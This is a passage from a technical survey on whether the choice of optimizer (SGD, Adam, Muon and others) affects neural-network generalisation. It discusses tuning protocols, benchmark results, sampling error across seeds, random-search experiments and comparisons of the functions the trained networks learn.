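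Suppose the training set has six positive and four negative examples. Starting from zero, SGD reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm, which puts a weight of 0.76 on the first feature and 0.09 on each constant feature. A new positive example then scores 0.93 and a new negative one −0.58, so the model classifies both correctly. AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam give all the weights the same absolute value, here 0.25. A new positive example then scores 0.75 and a new negative one 0.25, so the model labels every new example positive. If slightly more than half of all examples are positive, its test error is close to 50%.

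Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so they differ in generalisation in the strict sense. The difference depends on data in which many features each appear in only one example. Choi and colleagues add that the analysis ignores ε, the constant in the denominator of adaptive methods' updates.

Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, constructed a problem in which AdaGrad has lower test error than SGD. The useful features in this problem are rare, which suits AdaGrad. But SGD does worse because it converges very slowly, so the example concerns speed and doesn't counter the 2017 example.

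The experiments covered image classification, language modelling and two kinds of sentence parser, with five runs of each. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSprop, reached 9.60%. By epoch 100 the adaptive methods also had higher training error, so the final gap does not compare the methods at equal training error. The middle of training is more informative because, from about epoch 50, SGD had lower test error while the adaptive methods still had lower training error. In one of the parsing tasks, Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out sentences.

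Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial step size and the way it decayed, and left the other settings at their defaults.

### When one optimizer includes another

Choi and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with the settings the experimenter is free to vary. By this definition, Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ and Adam with a tuned ε are different optimizers. One optimizer includes another if its steps can be made as close as we like to the other's by choosing its settings.

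SGD with momentum includes plain SGD, because setting the momentum to zero gives SGD. Adam includes SGD with momentum, because a very large ε makes up nearly all of Adam's denominator. Suppose two weights have gradients of typical size 0.1 and 0.001. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam moves both weights by about the same amount. With ε = 10, the denominators are 10.1 and 10.001, so the steps are almost proportional to the gradients. The learning rate has to grow with ε, or the weights would hardly move.

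A perfectly tuned optimizer cannot do worse than one it includes as a special case, as long as the tuning and the comparison use the same metric. In practice the right settings could be too hard to find, so Choi and colleagues tested whether this holds on image and language tasks. They used preliminary searches to choose a range for each setting, checked that the best values were not at the edge of the range, and ran between 10 and 100 trials per optimizer. Within the error bars, no optimizer did worse than one it includes.

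They also reran the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 with the original code. When they tuned only the initial step size, the adaptive methods again had higher test errors. When they tuned momentum and ε as well, all four optimizers reached almost the same error. In their own training setup, tuning the step-size schedule was enough to remove the difference.

The result with tuned ε is ambiguous. Adam with a large ε is nearly SGD with momentum, so its good test error doesn't show whether ordinary Adam tends to find worse solutions. On ImageNet, for example, the best result came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475, which leaves very little adaptation. The schedule result is stronger evidence against the 2017 conclusion, because it closed the gap without turning the adaptive methods into SGD.

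Inclusion doesn't predict which of two optimizers will do better if neither includes the other, as with Path-SGD and SGD. Choi and colleagues found no consistent winner among RMSprop, Adam and NAdam, which also don't include each other.

### Separating the length of a step from its direction

An optimizer determines how far the weights move and in which direction. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two by "grafting", which takes the length of each step from one optimizer and the direction from another. If SGD's step is (0.3, 0.4) and Adam's is (0.1, 0.1), the SGD step has length 0.5, so the grafted step with Adam's direction is about (0.35, 0.35). In the main experiments, they grafted each layer separately.

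The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Each figure is an average of three runs, which differed by no more than 0.1 points.

| Length taken from | SGD's direction | Adam's direction | AdaGrad's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.4 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| Adam | 74.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| AdaGrad | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 |

AdaGrad alone was ten points behind SGD, but using SGD's step lengths closed more than eight points of that gap. AdaGrad divides its steps by a denominator that keeps growing, so if the gradients keep a constant size, its steps are 100 times smaller after 10,000 steps than at the start. When Agarwal and colleagues compensated with a multiplier that rose steadily during training, AdaGrad became competitive with SGD and Adam on ImageNet. The 2015 comparison used a constant nominal step size for AdaGrad, so its results there may be due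 more to shrinking steps than to the solutions it tends to reach.

The direction of the step also matters, since accuracy still ranges from 72.8% to 75.4% when the step lengths come from SGD. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not retune the grafted combinations or match the runs on training loss.

Grafting could also help explain Path-SGD's advantage. Combining Path-SGD's step length in each layer with SGD's direction would keep Path-SGD's division of movement among the layers but remove its corrections within them. If test error stayed the same, invariance to rescaling single units could not be the reason for the advantage.

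Agarwal and colleagues also tried to repeat the 2017 experiments. They reproduced the CIFAR-10 results almost exactly but reached the opposite conclusion for language modelling on *War and Peace*. They could not get a usable replication of either parsing experiment, partly because the software was out of date.

### Schedules and weight decay

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared fifteen optimizers on eight problems, using four tuning budgets and four step-size schedules. No optimizer was best in every case. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them.

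Their results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 show how much a schedule can matter. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches.

| Schedule | Tuning runs | Adam | SGD with momentum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step size | 75 | 54.84 ± 0.65 | 56.21 ± 0.67 | 1.4 |
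| Cosine: smooth decay | 50 | 55.14 ± 0.97 | 63.43 ± 0.56 | 8.3 |
| Trapezoidal: rise, plateau, decay | 75 | 58.52 ± 0.61 | 62.78 ± 0.34 | 4.3 |

Momentum gained about seven points from the cosine schedule, while Adam gained almost nothing. On the same data and network, Adam's disadvantage was therefore slight without the cosine schedule and very large with it.

With the constant step size, Adam and momentum ended with similar training losses, 1.79 and 1.84, so this is close to a matched comparison. Momentum's accuracy was 1.4 points higher. That gap is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

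Regularisation may explain the gap, though. Schmidt and colleagues used the same fixed penalty on the squared weights for every optimizer, and Adam applies such a penalty unevenly because it divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by that gradient's typical size. Suppose two weights both equal 1, their gradients have typical sizes of 0.1 and 0.001, and the penalty adds 0.0001 to each gradient. Under Adam, the penalty shrinks the second weight about 100 times as fast as the first, whereas under SGD it would shrink both at the same rate.

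Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW, which uses decoupled weight decay, to fix this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, describe the result as a clearer separation between shrinking the weights and rescaling the gradient. Using the same decay coefficient for every optimizer still doesn't make the comparison fair, because a step size of 0.1 then shrinks the weights 100 times as fast as a step size of 0.001.

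### The AlgoPerf competition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) proposed AlgoPerf, a benchmark in which the tuning protocol counts as part of the optimizer. Entrants must submit both an update rule and the range of settings to search, and they must use the same range for every task.

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the first competition, which received 18 submissions from ten teams. In the main division, the organisers drew five settings from each entrant's range and measured how long the fastest took to reach a target validation error on fixed hardware. They did this five times for each task and used the median time.

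A version of Shampoo won, training about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. Unlike Adam, Shampoo multiplies a layer's gradient by a matrix on each side, which lets it correct for weights whose gradients vary together. On ImageNet, it trained a vision Transformer to the target in 43% of the permitted time, compared with 91% for the baseline. Neither reliably reached the target with a 50-layer residual network on the same images, and only one submission in the division did.

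Shampoo's success is not evidence for rescaling invariance. Its step doesn't change when all of a layer's gradients are multiplied by a constant, so rescaling a whole layer produces the same errors as in Adam, 1/c and c.

AlgoPerf does not isolate generalisation either. It measures the time to reach a fixed validation error, which is what matters to someone who needs a trained model soon, but it does not match training losses. An optimizer can therefore reach the validation target early because it fits the training data quickly, because it generalises well from a moderate fit, or both. Entrants also choose their own regularisation.

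### Muon on images

Muon, which sets all the singular values of a layer's update to 1, is the main alternative to Adam and SGD in the newest comparisons. Its lead is largest in very short runs. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), Muon passed 52% accuracy after one epoch on ImageNet, while SGD reached 30.47%. The gap was smaller at 8 and 30 epochs, and the paper describes SGD as highly competitive in very long runs, such as 600 epochs. We would expect Muon's lead to shrink in longer runs if its main advantage is faster training.

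*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) has the most precise figures. They come from a convolutional network with two million weights, trained from 20 seeds per optimizer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with its standard error.

| Dataset | AdamW | SGD with momentum | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.37 ± 0.04 | 92.37 ± 0.03 | 93.88 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.93 ± 0.05 | 68.80 ± 0.06 | 72.12 ± 0.06 |

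AdamW and SGD perform practically equally in this comparison. Muon's lead is far too large to be due to the choice of seeds, but it may come from a closer fit to the training images, because the comparison uses final test results without matching the networks' training loss.

*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports a larger lead for Muon when training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10: about 92%, against 87.5% for AdamW and 87% for SGD with momentum. The runs used batches of 2,048 images and lasted 100 epochs, four times the paper's standard length, to let every optimizer converge. But each figure is an average over five step sizes, so an optimizer can score higher by tolerating poor ones. That tolerance is useful, but the averages don't show which optimizer does better at its best step size.

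In other comparisons, Muon may have been at a disadvantage because its settings were not fully tuned. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) used step sizes that earlier researchers had tuned for AdamW, so it calls its results a lower bound on what Muon can do. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trained networks on images altered to fool them and found that SGD did best on ImageNet. It draws no firm conclusion from this because Muon seemed more sensitive to its settings and needed further tuning.

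Muon also takes longer per step than AdamW. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) compared optimizers on data from simulated physical systems. After the same number of steps, Muon and SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, ended with a loss 18% below AdamW's. But an epoch took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP, so their advantage was much smaller at equal running time.

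### How a tuning protocol creates or removes a difference

A coarse grid of step sizes, such as the powers of ten in the 2015 comparison, can favour one optimizer by luck. Suppose an optimizer's test error is one percentage point higher when its best step size lies halfway between two grid values. Two equally good optimizers will then differ by a point if one has its best step size on the grid and the other has its best halfway between two values.

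The best value can also lie outside the grid. *Muon-C* (2026) compared Adam, Muon and a Muon variant on image generation, trying ten step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.001 for each. On small ImageNet pictures, the best step size for ordinary Muon was 0.001, the largest one tried, so a larger one might have reduced the variant's lead. Wilson and colleagues dealt with this problem by extending the grid whenever the best step size was at its end.

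Widening a search range can worsen results, because it spreads the same number of trials more thinly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* compared a broad range for AdamW with a narrow one inside it. After 20 trials, the typical best validation error of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one. For a vision Transformer, the figures were 22.0% and 23.6%. On average, only about two of the 20 trials in the broad range would have both a step size and a weight decay within the narrow limits. Anyone who gave AdamW the broad range and a new optimizer a well-chosen narrow one could report an improvement of a percentage point or more that came entirely from the ranges.

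Some differences between optimizers depend on a setting that the comparison left fixed. The same paper reports results for a Wide ResNet (a residual network with extra channels) trained on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and with Nesterov momentum, a variant of momentum that computes the gradient at a point further along the direction of the previous move. The table gives test error in per cent before and after a small change to the network's last block.

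| Optimizer | Standard network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 3.76 | 7.26 |
| AdamW | 4.07 | 4.20 |
| Nesterov momentum with warmup | 3.80 | 3.78 |

The modification raised the highest curvature at the start of training from 32 to 1,052. For plain gradient descent, that lowers the largest stable step size from about 0.06 to 0.002. Warmup, which raises the step size gradually over the first steps, restored the original performance. Without warmup, one would have concluded that AdamW generalises much better on the modified network, when the problem was unstable training.

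The length of a run interacts with the step-size schedule. The paper also trained the 50-layer network with AdamW for 186,666 and 233,333 steps, adjusting the step-size decay to fit each run. The median validation errors were 22.7% and 22.6%. A researcher who compared a new optimizer's short run with someone else's long AdamW run could claim that the new optimizer needs 20% fewer steps, although AdamW would have done about as well in the shorter run.

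The ranking of two optimizers can depend on when training stops. In one of the 2017 parsing experiments, Adam reached its best score on held-out sentences, 91.11, after 6 epochs. SGD took 18 epochs to reach that score and peaked at 91.24 in epoch 31, so it scores higher than Adam only if training runs long enough.

The choice of metric can also change which optimizer ranks best. In the experiment with 20 seeds, ordinary Muon had the lowest test loss, but a variant of Muon had the highest test accuracy. The metric used for tuning can also matter. Wilson and colleagues had no validation set for CIFAR-10, so they chose the settings with the lowest training loss and then compared test errors. Choi and colleagues repeated the selection with a validation set and found that the change made no difference in this case.

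### Sampling error and random seeds

A test set is a sample, so the error measured on it differs somewhat from the error on all possible images of the same kind. For a true error rate p and n independent test images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 10,000 images, an estimated error rate has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points if the error rate is 45% and 0.12 points if it is 1.5%. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error about √2 (1.4) times as large, or 0.70 and 0.17 points.

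The errors of two networks tested on the same images are correlated, because some images are hard for both. Only images that exactly one network gets wrong contribute to the difference in error. If those images make up a share d of the n test images and the two error rates are nearly equal, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

| Error of both networks | Standard error of one error rate | Of a difference, independent test sets | Of a difference, same images |
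|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45, if d is 20% |
| 1.5% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09, if d is 0.9% |

In the Wide ResNet experiment, Nesterov momentum beat AdamW on the standard network by 0.31 points, or 31 images. The standard error is about 0.28 points without pairing, so the gap could easily be due to the choice of test images. If the gap is real, it looks like a difference in generalisation, because AdamW had the lower training loss.

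The random seed is a separate source of uncertainty that even an unlimited test set would not remove. The standard deviations below, in percentage points of test accuracy, come from Schmidt and colleagues' ten runs per setting.

| Dataset | Adam, constant step size | Adam, cosine | Momentum, constant step size | Momentum, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
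| SVHN | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

In most cases the results varied less when the step size decayed, probably because with a constant step size the weights are still changing noticeably at the end, so the final accuracy depends on exactly when training stops. The 2015 comparison also used constant step sizes. Its networks were different, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but they suggest that gaps of less than a point between its single runs deserve little weight.

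Larger experiments also vary between seeds. The 50-layer network trained with AdamW had validation errors between 22.4% and 23.0% over 20 seeds.

An average can hide failed runs. Plain SGD with the cosine schedule had a mean accuracy of 42.3% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The ten runs would give these figures if seven reached 60% and three never rose above chance, which is 1%. Failures of that kind are a problem of unreliable training rather than poor generalisation.

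If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.65 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.92. Reducing that to 0.25, so that a real difference of half a point would stand out, takes about 14 seeds per optimizer. Extra seeds cannot reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test images. For Muon's 1.5-point lead on CIFAR-10, the standard error from the images is at most about 0.36 points, so neither seed variation nor the choice of test images is likely to explain the lead.

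Tuning also introduces bias. If 20 settings are equally good and their measured validation errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the 20 will look about 0.56 points better than it is. With 100 trials this bias grows to about 0.75 points, so the optimizer with more trials appears better on the validation set even if it is not. Measuring the chosen setting again with new seeds on a separate test set removes the bias.

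A precisely measured gap between optimizers can still come from unfair tuning. In 2017, the gap of almost two points between SGD and RMSprop on CIFAR-10 was nearly five times the standard error due to the choice of test images. Other researchers reproduced the gap, but it disappeared when Choi and colleagues tuned more settings.

### A design that would isolate generalisation

To find out whether one optimizer generalises better than another, an experimenter should give both the same number of tuning trials. Each optimizer needs its own range of step sizes, chosen in a pilot experiment and extended whenever the best value lies at the edge. The schedule, warmup and weight decay also need tuning for each optimizer. For adaptive methods, ε should stay small enough that the method still adapts, since otherwise the experiment may be comparing SGD with a method that behaves almost the same way.

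The experimenter should then compare test errors at equal training loss, measured on the whole training set without dropout, image distortions or any weight penalty. Comparing test errors when each run first reaches a given loss can mislead, because test error often falls sharply when the step size decays, and two optimizers may reach the same loss at different stages of their schedules. It is safer to train with each optimizer for several run lengths, let the step size decay fully in each run, and compare finished runs whose training losses match. Repeating this at several losses would show whether the difference depends on how closely the networks fit their data.

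Zhang and colleagues varied the step size and, separately, an exponent that moves the update gradually from SGD with momentum to Adam. When they compared networks at the same training loss, most of the effect of the step size disappeared, so the step size had mainly changed how far training had progressed. The exponent still affected how updates were distributed among the weights, but a difference in that distribution does not guarantee a difference in test error.

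Each optimizer should be run with the same ten or more seeds, using the same starting weights and batch order for each seed, and every network should be tested on the same images. The experiment's report should include the failed runs, the ranges searched and the spread between seeds. It should also give the number of steps and the running time each optimizer needed to reach the matched losses, so that readers can judge speed separately from generalisation.

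## Experiments that replace the optimizer or compare the learned functions

Comparing tuned gradient methods can show that one beats another, but not whether large networks need gradient descent to generalise at all. Some researchers have tested this by replacing the optimizer with random search, removing the noise from its gradients, or starting it from weights meant to make the network generalise badly. Others have checked whether networks with similar test errors learned the same function when trained with different optimizers.

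### Random search on small training sets

One simple way to replace the optimizer is to draw all the weights at random, check whether the network classifies every training example correctly, and draw again if it doesn't. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, call this Guess and Check. It accepts any weights that fit the training data, so the networks it finds are typical of the fitting networks in the region it samples. If these networks generalise as well as networks trained with SGD, then a bias in SGD towards particular solutions isn't needed to explain why SGD-trained networks generalise well.

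Chiang and colleagues drew each weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They used training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can fit so few images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Yet the random networks that fit the training set did much better than linear classifiers, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis: among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more space than those that don't.

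The training sets had to be tiny because a classifier that guessed at random would get 16 two-class labels right only once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used gradient-free searches that change one weight at a time or look for improvements near the best weights found so far. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's, but they note in their slides on the paper that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that moves gradually from a starting point may itself favour some solutions over others.

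#### How the starting scale changed the result

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the agreement to SGD's starting weights. They collected 2,000 LeNet networks per method that all correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, random search averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD averaged 83.6%. When SGD began from weights of a standard scale, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, while random search did about as well as before.

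Multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't affect random search, because it changes the size of the class scores but not their order. It does affect SGD, because large weights produce large scores, so the loss is already tiny by the time the network gets every training image right. If the correct class leads by 20, for example, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to that lead is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. SGD then practically stops, with some training images still close to the boundary between the classes.

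The comparison at similar training losses also favours the volume hypothesis. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits can make its loss arbitrarily small, so Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer's weights before sorting the networks into bins by loss. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without the bins. If SGD generalises well because it finds wide margins, comparing only networks with similar margins removes the advantage the comparison was meant to measure.

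The original normalisation also makes it hard to compare networks of different widths. Peleg and Hein instead divided the scores by the network's greatest measured sensitivity to its input. Among random networks in the same bin of the resulting loss, wider ones had lower test accuracy, whereas they had higher accuracy with the original normalisation. The original normalisation depends on how the hidden units are scaled, so rescaling a single unit could move a network to a different bin without changing the function it computes.

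#### Width, depth and a second round of training

Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy so that they did not have to choose a normalisation. They varied the width and depth of LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network, using up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. For each setting, they used each method to find 100 networks that fit the training images, and they repeated the experiment on four different sets of training images.

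Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but random search gained almost nothing from width, and its chance of finding a network that fit the training data stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth consistently hurt random search and either hurt SGD or made no difference, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks can do very well with enough data.

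They also used some of the random networks that fit the training data as starting points for SGD. Training error was already zero, but SGD still lowered the loss, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. The final networks were about as good as those SGD trained from ordinary starting weights. This is strong evidence that gradient training improves generalisation beyond what the architecture provides, at least for 16 images and two digits. It does not show that SGD improves generalisation more than Adam would.

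SGD's preference also has limits. The narrowest networks did much better on new images after training on 400 examples than on a small subset of them, and they still fitted all 400 perfectly. The weights learned from the 400 would also have fitted the subset, but SGD did not find weights as good when trained on the subset alone. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same with MNIST. Weights learned from all 60,000 images also had low loss on 1% of them, but training on that 1% never reached those weights. Their explanation is that good solutions occupy little of the volume of low-loss weights when data are few, and a larger share of what remains as data increase.

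### Random networks with up to 600 training images

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested whether random networks catch up as the training set grows. Drawing random weights until a network fit the training data would have taken too long, so they estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, a number they call g(A, Q). Each weight was either +1 or −1, so the number of settings was finite.

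Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, proposes flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)),

using its current estimates of g. After each proposal, it multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor above 1. This makes familiar combinations less attractive and pushes the walk towards rare ones. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and continues, until the estimates hardly change. The longest run took 645 hours.

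Among settings that fit every training image, the estimates peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly drawn setting would almost certainly have a test accuracy near that value. The table compares this accuracy with the results of gradient training for the smallest of three convolutional networks, which had about 76,000 weights. Accuracies are in per cent. The last column divides the random network's test error by the error after training on all images at once.

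| Dataset | Training images | Random | Adam, all images per step | Adam, small batches | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 1.4 |

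Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data increase. On MNIST, the gap in error between the random network and the one trained with full batches fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Both errors fell, but the ratio of the random network's error to the trained network's rose from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, both the gap and the ratio shrank, so the results support the conclusion more firmly there than on MNIST.

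The finding helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics. According to Pakman and colleagues, that study used larger training sets and often found that typical low-loss networks matched or beat networks trained with carefully optimised SGD, although in one example the effect disappeared in wide networks. Pakman and colleagues also found that width slightly helped random networks in five of six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no benefit. Such details may depend on the architecture and the data. Binary weights rule out weight rescaling, so these experiments leave out one of the main ways real optimizers differ.

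#### Proofs about random fitting networks

Randomly chosen networks that fit the training data can provably generalise, but under conditions that practical training sets rarely meet. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples to within a small tolerance. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could represent the true function. The large network can contain the small one in many ways, and small changes to the weights barely affect the result, so good solutions fill a large volume of weight space. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network misses the tolerance is at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

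Suppose w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10. Then wdWD is 200,000, far below the network's roughly 9 million weights. But for 784 inputs, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the full bound gives a guarantee only with more than 7 million examples, multiplied by a further constant that grows with the number of inputs. The theorem proves that generalisation does not always require a clever optimizer, but it does not explain the results of training on 60,000 digits.

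Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels, which the random network must also fit. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and the network has width W, their bound approaches a multiple of Wε as the data and depth grow. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000, Wε is 10, which is uninformative as an upper limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

The volume hypothesis also provably fails in some cases. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, in which a product of several matrices has to match some known measurements of an unknown matrix. They prove that random search generalises worse as the matrices get wider, but better as their number (the depth) grows. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite effect of depth in image classifiers, so neither result about depth holds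 generally.

Measurements around trained networks give the hypothesis more support. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that overfitting networks sit in smaller regions of similar behaviour than networks that generalise. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two others, and all thirteen generalised far better than a linear model. But a linear model is easy to beat, and the researchers acknowledge differences between the optimizers. The architecture could account for most of the success of all thirteen methods, and an optimizer could still reduce the remaining error.

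### Training without gradient noise

SGD's random batches add noise to its gradients, and many researchers have credited that noise with helping training find good solutions. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by using all the training images at every step. Peleg and Hein summarise the result as showing that gradient descent with explicit regularisation can perform comparably to SGD.

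So good test accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not depend on gradient noise. But the noise may still have an effect in ordinary training, because the added regularisation could be replacing that effect. Measuring the effect of noise alone would require varying the batch size while keeping the regularisation fixed.

The binary networks allow a small comparison without that added regularisation. Across three architectures, two datasets and three training-set sizes, full-batch training had higher average accuracy than minibatch training in 16 of 18 cases. Pakman and colleagues call the two methods gradient descent and SGD, but both used Adam with a step size of 0.0001. That step size may have suited full batches better, and some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the results give no sign that minibatch noise was needed, which agrees with the earlier finding that conjugate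 gradients on full batches did almost as well as SGD in wide networks.

### Starts that lead to poor solutions

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained image classifiers on random labels, then switched to the correct ones. Without explicit regularisation, the networks trained with SGD fit the correct labels but generalised poorly. When explicit regularisation was added, starting from random labels no longer hurt their final generalisation.

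This experiment holds the optimizer and the final training task fixed, so the starting weights must cause the difference. SGD therefore does not find good solutions from every starting point. Reports that SGD generalises well are evidence about SGD combined with ordinary starting weights and whatever regularisation the runs included.

Peleg and Hein's second round of training had the opposite outcome, with SGD recovering fully from random networks that already fitted the data. A plausible explanation is that random-label training forces a network to memorise many images individually, and undoing this may take large changes that fitting the new labels doesn't require. The random networks had memorised at most a handful of correctly labelled digits. However, the two experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has varied these factors separately.

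From random-label starts, SGD fits the correct labels but still generalises poorly. The unbalanced starts of 2015 mainly kept SGD from fitting the training images, so only the random-label result is clearly about generalisation.

### Distances and barriers between solutions

Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared where the solutions found by SGD and L-BFGS lie in the loss landscape. L-BFGS approximates Newton's method by using recent changes in the gradient to estimate curvature. The two researchers trained four kinds of small network on MNIST: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, recurrent networks, and autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images. For each pairing of network and optimizer, they trained from 75 random starts and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss.

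They then searched for low-loss paths between pairs of solutions. Each path began as a straight line, which an algorithm bent by adjusting ten sine waves to lower the total loss along the path, with a penalty on long steps. The barrier height was the greatest loss on the final path. Barriers between SGD solutions were lower than those between L-BFGS solutions in every network except the autoencoder. The L-BFGS weights were also larger and more spread out.

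When Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, L-BFGS and SGD had similar test losses. These losses are not independent measurements of performance, because they were also used to choose the stopping points. With longer training, L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss than SGD, but its test loss rose sharply in the three classifiers. This rise is a sign of overfitting, not evidence that L-BFGS reaches a worse solution at equal training loss.

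The experiment cannot show which feature of L-BFGS caused the differences. L-BFGS used curvature, searched for the best step size, and computed each step from all the training images, while SGD used batches of 64. A run of plain gradient descent on all the images would have helped to separate the effect of curvature from the effect of noise in the small batches.

Distances between weights are a poor guide to differences between functions, because rescaling can change the weights without changing the function. In the network u · ReLU(vx), the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equivalent, but at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), the product is 3.025 and the output is about three times the correct value. With input 1, target 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the loss rises to about 2 on the straight path between these two perfect solutions. A curved path that keeps uv = 1 has no such barrier.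 Yu and Morozov's method allows curved paths, but barriers can still depend on the scale of the weights because the method uses a limited set of curves and penalises long steps. Swapping hidden units causes a similar problem.

### Different forecasts with almost the same error

Comparing networks' outputs on the same new examples avoids the ambiguity of weights. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Error, Different Function* for forecasts of how much S&P 500 stock prices would vary the next day. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a Transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a controlled memory) with each of SGD, Adam and Muon. For each of the twelve combinations, they tuned the step size and weight decay, then trained with 13 seeds.

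The average normalised squared errors ranged from 0.575 to 0.591. Of 66 pairwise comparisons, 59 showed no statistically significant difference, but the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two errors are equal. The researchers also tested whether each difference was smaller than a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.005, 31 pairs passed, and at 0.001 none did. A simple linear model designed for this task had an error of 0.567, lower than that of any network.

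Cortesi and colleagues compared the functions by taking the root mean square difference between two networks' forecasts on 564,795 test observations. The table gives the average difference, in standardised units, for pairs of runs with the same optimizer and pairs with different ones.

| Network | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One Adam and one Muon run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 |
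| Convolutional | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 |
| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 |

For the first three networks, changing the optimizer altered the forecasts more than changing the seed did. For the Transformer, the difference was too small to be clear. To remove the seed's influence, all three optimizers were then given the same starting weights and the same order of data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from different optimizers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of one optimizer. The exception was the Adam–Muon pair for the Transformer.

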